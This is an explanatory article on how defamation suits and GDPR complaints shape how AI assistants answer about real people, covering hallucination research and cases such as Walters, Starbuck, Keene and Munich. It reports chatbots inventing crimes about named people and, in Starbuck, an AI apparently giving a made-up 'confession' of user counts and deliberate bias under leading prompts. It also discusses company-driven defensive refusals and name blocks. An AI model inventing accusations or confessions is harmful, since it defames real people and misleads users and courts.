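# How fear of lawsuits shapes what AI assistants say about people: blocked names, refusals and disclaimers

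## How a chatbot's statement about a person creates legal risk

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude use a language model to write a new answer to each question. Some answers contain false statements about real people that damage their reputations. The person harmed can sue the company behind the assistant or complain to a regulator. Some companies have responded by blocking particular names, training models to decline questions about private individuals, or attaching warnings to answers.

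A legal dispute can begin when a chatbot makes a false claim about someone. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of responses to AI incidents, describes a case in which ChatGPT, when asked about a man in Norway, falsely said he had killed two of his sons and been sentenced to 21 years in prison.

### Why models invent facts about people

A language model learns the patterns in an enormous body of text during pretraining. Its developers then refine it with examples, feedback and scored tests, a stage called post-training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, to both stages.

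A model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but it can't work out a birthday from other facts about a person, and 364 wrong dates look as plausible as the right one. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model generates errors at least roughly twice as often as it would misjudge whether a statement is valid if used as a classifier. For facts without a pattern, this implies a minimum error rate. If 20 percent of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a freshly pretrained model should get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. A criminal record is a similar kind of fact, since a name and a job don't reveal whether someone has a conviction. When little has been written about a person, perhaps one staff page and one local news item, most facts about them appear only once.

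The floor on errors applies only to the pretrained model. A model that always answered "I don't know" would never err, and post-training could in principle teach a model to give that answer when it doesn't know. But most tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. In May 2025 the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's own birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

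Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found directions in a model's internal representations that track whether it can recall facts about a name. By adjusting activity along those directions, they could make the model refuse questions about famous subjects or invent attributes for unknown ones. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that makes the model decline to answer by default. Features that respond to familiar names suppress this circuit. The model answered questions about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declined those about an unknown "Michael Batkin". When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, it consistently replied that Batkin played chess. The same error can occur without intervention when a model recognizes a name but has no other information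 about the person. If that holds generally, the people most at risk of invented claims are those with a small public record, such as a town councillor or someone who has written a few articles, rather than those with none.

Assistants differ a good deal in how they respond to names they don't recognize. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models about 4,685 people and things and told them to answer "unknown" if they did not recognize the name. On average, only about one model in eight recognized a given gold medalist of the International Mathematical Olympiad. When they did not recognize the medalist, some models mostly admitted it, while others never refused and always gave a confident biography. About a third of all non-refusal answers contained no specific fact that the judging model could credit. This is not a rate of fabrication, because it includes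 vague answers as well as invented ones.

The wording of the question also matters. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested six small open models with questions about made-up terms and events. The models treated the thing as real in 16.2 percent of cases when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4 percent when asked what it meant. The benchmark leaves out people, but by analogy, "What was she convicted of?" is probably riskier than "Was she ever convicted?" Training can reduce the effect. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on an open model, describes a test for defamation of private people that used leading prompts about a nonexistent lawsuit. The model rejected the premise almost every time, except in the one language tested that has little training text.

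### The layers of an assistant

The model is only one part of the product. When a user asks about a named person, the company has already put a system prompt before the question. This is a set of standing instructions, normally hidden from the user, that may include rules for handling questions about individuals. The model may then search the web and write from the pages it finds instead of relying on what it retained from training.

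Search helps with obscure people because it gives the model information about them. According to *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, the longer-term change to ChatGPT in the Norwegian case is that it now searches current news articles when it looks for information. Search can also introduce errors, such as attributing a real crime to the wrong person. *Defamation in the AI Age* (Lambert, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Bing confused the technologist Jeffery Battle with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist.

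The draft answer may then pass through an output filter, software outside the model that checks the text and can stop or delete it before or while the user reads it. The interface often carries a notice that the assistant can make mistakes.

What a fix can achieve depends on where the company applies it. Retraining the model is slow, and its effects are hard to confine to one person. The company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, but the model may not follow it every time. A filter can catch an exact string of letters with near certainty, but a simple one cannot determine whether the sentence around a name is true or which person with that name it is about. A notice in the interface does not change the answer itself.

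### When a false statement becomes defamation

Defamation is a false statement of fact about an identifiable person, communicated to someone else, with the required degree of fault and resulting damage. Jurisdictions divide this definition into elements differently. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), the Delaware Superior Court lists five under Delaware law: a defamatory statement, its publication to a third party, a reference to the plaintiff, the third party's understanding that the statement is defamatory, and injury.

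Several elements of defamation are hard to apply to a chatbot. "Publication" requires only one reader besides the subject, but this is harder to show for an assistant, which writes a new answer for each user out of public view, than for a newspaper, which prints the same words for everyone. Someone who discovers a falsehood by asking a chatbot about himself has shown only that he received it. Inforrm, a blog on media law, points out that answers can vary even between similar prompts, which makes it hard to count how many people saw a false statement. Companies also argue that an answer is not a statement of fact when the user has seen warnings about errors, and a Georgia court accepted this argument from OpenAI in 2025.

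The rules on damage vary by place. In Delaware, plaintiffs do not have to prove financial loss for certain categories of statement. In Tennessee, plaintiffs must prove damage, but they can do so with evidence of humiliation or emotional distress. English law requires serious harm to reputation, which is hard to show if the only person who read the chatbot's answer did not believe it.

In the United States, the degree of fault a plaintiff must prove depends on whether the plaintiff is a private person or a public figure. A private person, meaning someone who holds no public role and has not sought public attention on the matter, generally has to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care over the truth. A public figure has to prove actual malice, a standard the Supreme Court set in *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* in 1964. Actual malice means publishing a statement while knowing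 that it is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is, and has little to do with spite. The plaintiff must eventually prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

Both standards assume that the publisher has a mind, which software lacks. A plaintiff must trace actual malice to the people in the company who were responsible for the publication, as Adams explains, but no employee reads a chatbot's answer before the user does. One way around this is to look at how the company built the product. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that a model's creator should be liable if a defective design caused the defamatory output. Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* suggests that courts may ask whether a company was reckless in designing, training or deploying its model, or in failing to correct it after a complaint. Actual malice is hard to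 prove this way, because every developer knows that its model sometimes errs, but this is very different from knowing that it will accuse a particular person of a particular crime.

Giving the company notice, which means telling it that a specific statement is false or unlawful, can close that gap. The law may then expect the company to act, and if the assistant repeats the accusation, the plaintiff can argue that responsible people knew and let it continue. This argument can build on an older doctrine, under which someone who learns that their own online post is defamatory and leaves it up can be liable for failing to remove it. In October 2025 Lambert still listed the effect of notice among the open questions about AI defamation. Nine months later Adams held that written notices to Google's legal department could help support a claim of actual malice, though only at the stage where a court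 takes the plaintiff's allegations as true.

A chatbot's false statement is harder to remove than an online post, which its author can delete. The falsehood exists as a tendency to produce certain words, perhaps in many variants and only in response to some questions. A company that receives a complaint therefore has to stop the system from producing the statement again, and its legal exposure rises while it looks for a way. Legal exposure is the chance that a company will face a claim, an investigation or a fine, multiplied by what that would cost it.

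### Does Section 230 protect the company?

Websites that host other people's posts seldom face this problem in the United States. Section 230, enacted in 1996, bars plaintiffs from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230 Immunity and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains that a service loses this protection if it helped create or develop the content. Many courts ask whether the service "materially contributed" to whatever makes the content unlawful. For instance, a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected Google when a search result wrongly suggested that a man had been involved in a case of indecency with a child, because Google had only trimmed and reformatted text from elsewhere.

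With a chatbot, the dispute is over who provided the words. Former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, told the Washington Post in 2023 that a service is immune only if it did not help create the content. Reason reports that Cox therefore considers AI companies unprotected. The law professor Eugene Volokh reaches the same conclusion in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) summarizes an opposing argument by a scholar named Arias that all of a model's content comes from third parties, so the platform cannot be the speaker. Defenders of this view can also cite two federal trial courts that protected search engines' automatic suggestions, reasoning that the suggested terms only reflected connections other websites and users had already made.

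The defenders' argument looks weak when an assistant invents a crime, because no third party made the accusation, even if third parties supplied the words. The argument is stronger when an assistant accurately summarizes a newspaper report that was itself wrong, and the answer may well differ between those cases.

As of August 2026, no court had settled whether Section 230 protects AI companies from liability for what their chatbots say. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still called it an issue of first impression that month. The nearest rulings concern Meta's advertising tools. In *Forrest* (2024) and *Bouck* (2026), a federal trial court in California treated it as a question of fact whether Meta's generative AI had contributed enough to the ads for Meta to lose protection. *Bouck* does not bind other courts, as Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) notes. AI companies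 have not relied heavily on Section 230. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) found that many chatbot disputes depend on legal theories that do not involve it, and Google did not include it among the three grounds on which it asked the Delaware court to dismiss Starbuck's claim.

The protection of Section 230 has also become less dependable. On August 10, 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, ruled that Section 230 is a defense against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick of Techdirt objected that the law's main value was getting bad cases thrown out early. A proposal to end Section 230 over two years was also pending in Congress in mid-2026, according to a California Assembly document. A company that loses this protection can still win its case, because the plaintiff must prove every element of defamation, but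 it may have to pay for years of litigation first.

### Data-protection rights

People in Europe can also use the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires organizations that handle personal data to keep it accurate. People can demand that an organization correct inaccurate data or, in some circumstances, erase it. They can complain to a regulator without proving actual malice or damage to their reputation. The Norwegian man filed such a complaint with the help of noyb, a digital rights group, which argued that ChatGPT's story breached the accuracy rule.

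### Three ways to limit the risk

A name block is a rule that stops an assistant's answer whenever a particular name appears or a user asks about it. The rule can be part of an output filter, which stops the answer without assessing what the sentence says. If the text never reaches a reader, it has not been published in the legal sense.

A model declines questions about people with no public role because the company has trained it to, or has instructed it to in the system prompt. Such a refusal may protect the person from a stalker or a false rumor. If its main purpose is to protect the company from a legal claim, it is a defensive refusal. Users often cannot tell which purpose a refusal serves, because the wording can be identical.

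Hedging boilerplate allows the answer but adds stock caveats, such as advice to consult a professional or verify important facts, whether or not the answer needs them. The model can generate these caveats itself, or the interface can display a standing notice that serves the same purpose. In a lawsuit, the company can cite them as evidence that it took care to warn people and that no reasonable reader would have taken the answer as fact.

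## What courts have decided about false statements by chatbots

Few courts have ruled on a chatbot's false statement about a real person, and they disagree about how far a warning protects the company. As of October 2025, no US court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in an article on TechYes. The main American rulings since then, in Delaware, Illinois and Minnesota, decided only whether or where a case could continue. OpenAI won the earliest case outright.

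### Walters v. OpenAI

On May 3, 2023, journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit the Second Amendment Foundation had filed against the attorney general of Washington State. Riehl edited AmmoLand.com, a gun rights website, and sat on the foundation's board. According to Bar and Bench's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*, he wanted a summary of the foundation's press release and legal complaint.

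ChatGPT warned Riehl that it could not open his link and had no information about the period when the foundation filed the suit, which was after its training data ended. It still produced a summary in which the complaint accused Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters was a spokesman for the foundation, but he was not a party to the suit and the real complaint did not mention him. Riehl found the claim suspicious, and within 90 minutes he knew that ChatGPT had made it up.

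Walters sued OpenAI that June. The suit appears to have been the first over defamation by a chatbot, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). OpenAI filed a motion to dismiss, which tests whether a claim could succeed if everything the plaintiff alleges were true. Judge Tracie Cason denied the motion in January 2024. Her ruling, the Gwinnett County Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's Amended Complaint*, is one paragraph long and gives no reasons.

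After the two sides gathered evidence, Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment on May 19, 2025. Summary judgment ends a case without a trial when there is no genuine dispute about the facts and one side must win on them. She gave three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

Cason first considered whether ChatGPT had communicated a fact about Walters at all, judging the answer as a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position" would. Such a reader knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional responses", had seen repeated warnings about errors, and had received a response stating that the model could not have information about the lawsuit in question. Cason concluded that this reader would not have taken the accusation as fact without trying to verify it. Riehl himself had not believed it either. OpenAI had built its defense around this point, and the headings in its *Memorandum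 of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describe the information as obviously erroneous and Riehl's check as immediate.

To prove fault, Walters needed evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he offered none. He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent in releasing ChatGPT at all, knowing that it would hallucinate. Cason answered that this would amount to strict liability, which applies no matter how much care a company takes, and would make every developer that operates a large language model liable for all its mistakes.

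Cason also found that Walters had to show actual malice because he was a public figure with a large national audience who had spoken publicly on gun rights. Walters pointed out that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing it made errors, but he had no evidence that anyone at the company could have known this particular answer would probably be false. OpenAI's expert testified that the company's efforts to reduce hallucinations led the industry, and Walters did not call anyone to contradict him.

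The claim for damages failed too. Walters conceded under questioning that he had lost nothing, and he could not get punitive damages because he had never requested a retraction, as the law required. A court can award presumed damages without proof of loss, but Walters had admitted that he was not harmed. Presumed damages would also have required actual malice because the accusation touched on a matter of public concern.

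### What if the user had believed it?

If Riehl had believed ChatGPT and printed the accusation, and Walters had lost sponsors as a result, OpenAI could not have argued that Riehl disbelieved the accusation or that nobody had suffered a loss.

It could still argue that Riehl was unreasonable to believe the answer, but the strength of that argument depends on the warnings. The strongest warnings in *Walters* were specific to the conversation, in which ChatGPT told Riehl that it could not read the document he was asking about. An assistant that can search the web and open links has less reason to give that warning, and its user may see only a standing notice that AI can make mistakes. If that notice were enough to make every reader's belief unreasonable, no one could win a defamation case over a chatbot that displayed one. The law professor Eric Goldman likewise writes in a blog post, *ChatGPT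 Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, that such lawsuits would be moot if the disclaimers sufficed. Cason did not need to decide whether a standing notice is enough, because Riehl knew better than to believe the answer.

Her ruling on fault does not depend on what Riehl believed, so OpenAI would probably have won even if he had been fooled. But it won on fault largely because of gaps in Walters's evidence. He had no expert on the safeguards a careful developer would use, and nothing suggests that he had told OpenAI about the falsehood before ChatGPT repeated it to someone else. A better prepared plaintiff could present an expert and proof of such a warning.

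Goldman worries that if courts measure care by industry practice, OpenAI is big enough to set the standard it has to meet, while a smaller company with fewer resources might fall below it. Goldman also thinks the case was so weak that it offers only limited lessons about future ones. That seems right about the disclaimers, but the rejection of strict liability is more general, and other developers will probably cite it even when the plaintiff has a stronger case.

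### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck is a filmmaker and activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programs. In October 2025, two months after settling a similar dispute with Meta, he sued Google in Delaware. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported at the time that he was seeking $15 million. The account below is his, and the judge had to accept it as true on a motion to dismiss.

In December 2023 Starbuck learned that Bard, Google's first chatbot, was linking him to a notorious white supremacist and would argue for his execution when asked. He complained in a post on X that tagged Google and its chief executive. A Google employee contacted him the same day, and they corresponded by email. In February 2024, when Google merged Bard into Gemini, the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. Starbuck later sent Google two letters, which its legal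 department received on or around July 31 and August 12, 2025.

Starbuck sued over 22 answers that Google's AI products gave between August 14 and October 17 of that year. The answers included claims that he had raped a minor, abused an ex-wife who does not exist, joined the January 6 riot at the US Capitol, and shot a man in the leg. He says the products also invented sources for their claims. Google does not contend that any of the 22 statements is true.

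All 22 statements at issue in Starbuck's suit against Google came well after the merger. In the opinion, the Bard episode is only background that may help to show what Google knew. Some accounts misdescribe the case. A Google spokesperson said in October 2025 that the claims mostly concerned Bard hallucinations that the company had dealt with in 2023, and Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), a reprinted Bloomberg report, also presents Bard's answers as the basis of the suit.

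Judge Meghan Adams denied Google's motion on July 24, 2026. The result depended heavily on Delaware's rules for this stage of a case, which require a plaintiff only to describe a claim that could possibly succeed. Federal courts require more than a possibility, though less than a probability. Eugene Volokh discussed Delaware's "unusually permissive" rules in a July 2026 recording for the Hoover Institution.

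Google argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the 22 answers. Adams thought Starbuck had said enough. Starbuck described two people who approached him in 2025 after a Google AI product made claims about him, and one of them asked whether assault allegations against him were real. He did not name them, and his lawyer acknowledged at the hearing that this would probably become a problem later, when they would have to testify.

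Google also relied on *Walters*, with little success. Adams pointed out that OpenAI had won after both sides had produced evidence about who saw which warning, and there was no such evidence in Delaware. Starbuck's complaint did not mention a disclaimer, and the judge declined Google's request to take notice of its disclaimers because she could not tell what they said, how prominent they were, or whether people asking about Starbuck had seen them. Delaware law also differs from *Walters* on the reader's state of mind. A plaintiff must show that the recipient would understand the statement as defamatory, but not that the recipient believed it.

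The next issue was actual malice. Starbuck's two letters mattered here because Google received them before any of the 22 answers appeared. The court had not seen the letters, but Adams reasoned that they might have identified the same falsehoods and might have reached the employees responsible for the AI's output, who might then have chosen to do nothing. Google objected that its lawyers do not control what Gemini writes. Adams was not ready to rule out that they had a role, because managing such a product is "certainly a team effort".

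The case will eventually have to address the timing of the letters. A letter that arrived on August 12 could only have warned Google about earlier answers, not one that Gemini first generated on October 17. If those earlier answers also accused Starbuck of sexual assault, the letter is good evidence that Google knew about later accusations of the same kind. It is much weaker evidence about the claim that he shot someone, unless the law treats a warning about one false claim as a warning about all of them. That would be a heavy burden for a company whose product can keep generating new false accusations, but a narrower rule would let the company ignore complaints as long as the falsehoods kept changing.

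### The chatbot as a witness

Part of Starbuck's evidence is the chatbot's own output. According to his complaint, Google's AI produced responses saying that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" meant to damage people with whom Google's executives disagree politically. Starbuck cites the first statement as evidence that other people saw the falsehoods, and the second as evidence of actual malice.

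Google replied that Starbuck was being inconsistent, since most of his complaint says that the AI makes things up about him and this part asks the court to believe it. The company also suggested that someone had prompted the AI to produce the confession. Adams declined to dismiss the allegations on either ground. She wrote that the AI might track which users it has misinformed and have counted them correctly. It might also be able to examine its own programming and have accurately reported what it found.

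This is very unlikely, given how language models work. A model does not learn from its training how many people have asked about Starbuck, because those conversations happen later and with other users. It could have that number only if Google had connected it to its usage records. It also has no special access to what executives wanted when they approved its design. When a user presses it for a number or a motive, it can make one up as easily as it makes up a birthday.

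Adams did not find that the confession was reliable. She called the theory "sensational" and said the parties could revisit it after discovery, when each side must hand over relevant evidence. Google's records should show roughly how many users asked about Starbuck, and may show what answers they got.

Even so, a plaintiff who gets a confession out of a chatbot can now use it in a complaint, at least in Delaware. Leading questions are easy to ask and discovery is expensive for the company being sued, so this adds to a company's legal exposure even if courts eventually decide that such a confession proves nothing.

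The ruling settles less than the headlines implied. Adams did not decide whether an AI's output can be defamatory, because Google had accepted for purposes of the motion that it can. She left the effect of disclaimers for later and did not decide which employees' knowledge counts as Google's. She also did not choose between Delaware and Tennessee law, because Starbuck's account of his emotional distress, including fear of attacks on his family, was enough under either. Starbuck could still lose, as Walters did on every point 16 months after surviving a motion to dismiss.

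### Wolf River and the other American suits

Wolf River Electric's lawsuit against Google best tests the limits of *Walters*. Wolf River, a solar contractor in Minnesota, noticed in late 2024 that customers were canceling. According to PPC Land, former customers said they had found claims through Google that the company had settled a lawsuit brought by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued Wolf River. The company blames AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google places above its search results, and says none of the web pages cited in them contained the accusation. It sued in March 2025.

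In one example from Wolf River's complaint, a customer raised the accusation with the company in March 2025 and canceled a $150,000 contract, even though the chief executive had explained that it was false. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million in a letter served with the complaint, and later estimated its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. These are the company's own figures, and it could have difficulty proving that an AI summary caused all of the losses.

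The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) calls the case considerably stronger than earlier ones, because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of lost business. If so, it needs to prove only negligence, and Google cannot say that nobody was harmed. Google would also struggle to argue that readers ignored the summary when they canceled contracts over it. The customer with the $150,000 contract may not have been certain that the accusation was true, but a homeowner can choose another contractor without being certain. A test based only on whether the reader believed a statement would miss that harm.

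The rulings published so far concern only which court should hear the case. Google moved it to federal court, which large companies often prefer, partly because federal judges have a reputation for dismissing cases more readily. In January 2026 Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota's courts because Google had moved it too late. Google had 30 days to do so after the letter about the $24.7 million, but waited nearly three months.

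A federal court in Illinois has apparently gone further in the case of James Keene, an author and former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. The account comes from *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a report by Bot Mutiny, a small site that follows court dockets. Keene says that in May 2025 an AI Overview described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and that Google cited as its source a Wikipedia article that did not mention a life sentence. He complained to Google several times, and he says the company apologized privately and blamed an unknown error.

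Google told the judge in January 2026 that its disclaimers would keep ordinary users from taking the summaries as fact, according to Mealey's, *Google* (2026). In September Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the case proceed because the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared, Bot Mutiny reports. If that account is right, Keene met the federal standard for proceeding, which is stricter than Delaware's.

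In his amended complaint, filed on October 14, 2026, Keene says that Google's AI Overviews kept accusing him of crimes after he complained. He says one in June 2026 again described him as serving a life sentence, this time in North Carolina, one in July called him a drug and gun dealer, and one in late September called him a former drug "kingpin". If Keene's account is accurate, Google had more than a year to fix the problem, and the accusations kept changing. He argues that this shows actual malice. Google could answer that the problem is hard to fix, and that wanting to stop a falsehood and failing is different from not caring. Because Keene counts as a limited public figure, he will have to prove actual malice.

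In another suit, *Murray v. Alphabet*, which is at an earlier stage, a Utah man says that an AI Overview invented sex crime allegations against him. He says the allegations appeared nowhere else, and Reason's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* notes that he does not accuse Google of repeating somebody else's false claim. This is typical of these suits and makes it harder for a company to blame its sources.

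### The Munich ruling

A German court was much less receptive to the argument that users know not to trust AI answers. Two Munich publishers, one a subsidiary of the other, sued Google over AI Overviews that linked them to fraudulent schemes and subscription traps. The Munich I Regional Court ruled on May 28, 2026, that Google was directly liable for the false claims.

The judges treated the AI Overview as Google's own speech because it combined and rewrote material from other websites into what they called "independent, new, and substantive statements". The sources it cited did not support the accusations. According to a translation quoted by PC Gamer, the court reasoned that only Google influences the AI and the algorithms behind it. This reasoning makes it hard for a company to argue that it merely passes on other people's words. An advisory from JetStream Security, a security vendor,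 adds that the court refused Google the protection that EU law gives to services hosting other people's content. The court also refused to apply the notice-and-takedown procedure used for ordinary search engines, which lets a company wait for a complaint before it has to act.

Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. Connor reported for Deutsche Welle that the court rejected this argument because the summary could be understood on its own and gave readers no sign that it might be unreliable. According to Security Management, the judges also held that free speech rights do not cover the AI's statements, because an algorithm produced them.

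The court issued a temporary injunction that forbids Google to repeat the claims and made the company pay 80 percent of the legal costs, but it did not order damages. Google can be fined up to €250,000 for each breach, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says*. Google said it would appeal, so the ruling was not final.

### What the rulings reward

Warnings helped OpenAI in Georgia but did not help Google in Munich, and they may or may not help Google in Delaware and Illinois. Some of the difference comes from the products. ChatGPT told Riehl that it could not read the document he was asking about, whereas the accusation in Google's summary was worded confidently and appeared at the top of a search page. A specific admission that the chatbot lacks information should therefore protect a company better than a general label. But a general label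 costs almost nothing to display, and no American court has yet ruled that it is worthless.

Under *Walters*, companies also benefit from trying to reduce errors, or at least from being able to prove that they tried. Walters had to show that OpenAI had been careless, and he offered nothing to counter its expert's testimony about the efforts it had made. OpenAI did not have to show that ChatGPT was accurate about people like him. The German injunction, however, applies to the text that appears on the screen, so good intentions and heavy spending on quality would be little help to Google if it repeated the claims.

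Google's response to complaints could matter most in the *Starbuck* and *Keene* cases. Google would have a stronger defense against both men if it could show that someone read their complaints and stopped the false statements. How it stopped them would matter less, because either a corrected answer or no answer would have ended the publication. Google argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem, but Adams found no rule requiring him to.

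Stopping an assistant from answering questions about someone is usually easier than correcting its answers. To correct Gemini's answers about Starbuck, Google would have to prevent every variation on the accusations, including ones that nobody had seen yet. To comply with the Munich injunction, it could try to keep each forbidden claim out of every future summary, risking €250,000 each time it failed, or it could stop showing AI summaries when people search for the two publishers. None of these courts had to consider what users lose when an assistant stops answering questions about someone, because no user had sued over a missing answer.

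## Data-protection complaints and the choice between correcting and blocking

A defamation suit is mostly about whether a company should pay for a false statement, while a complaint under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is more about what the company must do with the statement once someone objects. The person may want it corrected or erased, but OpenAI has told regulators that sometimes the best it can do is keep the statement out of ChatGPT's answers.

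### What the GDPR requires

Article 5 of the GDPR requires organizations to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate personal data without delay. Articles 16 and 17 give people the right to have their data corrected or erased, and Article 15 lets them see what data an organization holds about them and where it came from. Personal data means any information about an identifiable person, so an invented conviction counts as much as a real one, even if only the person it describes has read it. Regulators can order a company to fix a breach, restrict its use of the data in the meantime, and fine it up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

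The duty has limits, because the law measures accuracy against an organization's purpose in using the data. OpenAI told Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, that it had clearly told users ChatGPT was not an accurate source of information. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) summarizes the view of a joint task force of European regulators, which considered this point in May 2024. The task force accepted that OpenAI uses personal data to train a model, not necessarily to supply accurate facts. But users will probably take the answers as accurate, so OpenAI has to explain how unreliable they can be, and even a good explanation does not release it from the accuracy duty. The warnings that helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's lawsuit in Georgia would help it much less under data-protection law.

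### Why there is no record to edit

Correcting a birth date in a customer database means changing one field. At a hearing in April 2024, OpenAI told the Garante that ChatGPT's model has no database behind it, only numbers it uses to predict the most likely next word. No single number holds a person's birth date. The answer depends on many numbers together, which also affect answers about other people.

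Cleaning up the training data does not help with a model that has already learned from it. Saha and Sinha (2025) point out in *A Study of Privacy-preserving Language Modeling Approaches* that a developer using this method must retrain the model every time it wants to stop another piece of text from reappearing, so the method is a poor fit for a few corrections. Other methods can remove information from a finished model with less computation, but they are imperfect. A hallucination, such as an invented murder, may also have no source in the training data to remove.

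OpenAI described its procedure to the Garante in November 2023. When someone reports an error, the company tries to correct it, for example by fine-tuning (training the model further on selected examples). If that isn't enough, it keeps the person's information out of ChatGPT's answers. For erasure requests, it stops ChatGPT from returning the data and filters it out of the training material for future models. Neither step removes anything from the current model. Someone who asks for a correction that OpenAI cannot make may therefore get much the same result as someone who asks for erasure.

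### The wrong birth date

On April 29, 2024, the digital rights group noyb complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of an unnamed public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT had repeatedly gotten wrong. Max Schrems, noyb's founder and a lawyer known for his legal battles with Meta, confirmed to Fortune that he was the public figure (*Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations*, 2024).

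Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the company refused because it could not correct the data. It said it could block answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking all information about him. noyb also complained that OpenAI had not told Schrems what data it held on him or where the data came from, and asked the regulator to order compliance and impose a fine.

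Blocking everything about Schrems to fix one date would be disproportionate. Users would lose accurate answers about his court cases, and he would no longer appear in a tool that many people use to look things up. ChatGPT could instead have told users that it didn't know the date, and noyb objected that it kept guessing. An assistant that admits it doesn't know someone's birthday has stated nothing false about him, so that answer would satisfy the accuracy rule, at least on this point. Training a model to give that answer reliably is difficult because the usual tests reward guessing.

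The complaint has moved slowly. In May 2024 the Austrian regulator tried to broker a settlement and warned that it would otherwise send the case to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European establishment. OpenAI replied to Schrems's request for his data that June, but noyb considered the reply incomplete. Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. The noyb case log *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* still listed it as pending in December 2025, 19 months after filing.

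### Arve Hjalmar Holmen

noyb's second complaint concerned the Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of killing two of his sons. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, who has no public role, had asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer described the boys, aged 7 and 10, as found dead in a pond near the family's home in Trondheim in December 2020, and added that he had tried to murder a third son. The story contained several true details. Holmen does come from Trondheim and has three sons, and the age gap was close to the real one. Those details would have made the rest more convincing to anyone who knew him slightly.

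Holmen complained to OpenAI and got a template reply, according to the complaint that noyb (2025) filed with Norway's regulator on March 20, 2025. noyb asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model to produce accurate results about Holmen. It also suggested a fine.

By then ChatGPT had changed. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reported OpenAI's response that the case concerned an earlier version and that it had since updated its models. noyb conceded in the complaint that web search might make ChatGPT less likely to repeat the story, although the original conversation remained available through a link. But search does not change what the model would write about Holmen without it, and noyb still wanted OpenAI to fine-tune the model itself.

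noyb tried to keep this case out of Ireland. It argued that OpenAI's Dublin office had a small, mostly sales staff and no real say over the model, and that OpenAI had probably opened it to benefit from the Irish regulator's "protection by inaction". The attempt failed, at least in practice, and by June 30, 2025, the Irish commission was the lead authority. About 20 months after the complaint, noyb still listed it as pending, with no later entry in the log.

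A name block would affect the two men very differently. There is a correct birth date for Schrems, and people have good reasons to ask about him. Few people have reason to ask ChatGPT about Holmen, and if it declined to answer, he would lose little and be safe from the accusation. Blocking may therefore be a tolerable remedy for Holmen, even if it is a bad one for Schrems.

### Italy's order and the annulled fine

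Italy's regulator, the Garante, had acted before either complaint. On March 30, 2023, it temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, citing false information about individuals among other problems. It suspended the ban in April on several conditions. One was that OpenAI provide a tool through which people in Italy, including those who had never used ChatGPT, could have inaccurate data corrected, or erased if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI set up a form for objections and deletions. It reported that it was still researching correction and that people could send in requests in the meantime.

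Guido Scorza, whose name was one that ChatGPT would not write, sat on the Garante's board when the regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. The Garante fined the company for failing to report a data breach to it, failing to show a legal basis for training, giving people too little information, not checking users' ages, and mishandling a public information campaign it had ordered. It had also formally accused OpenAI of generating inaccurate data, but none of the fine was for that.

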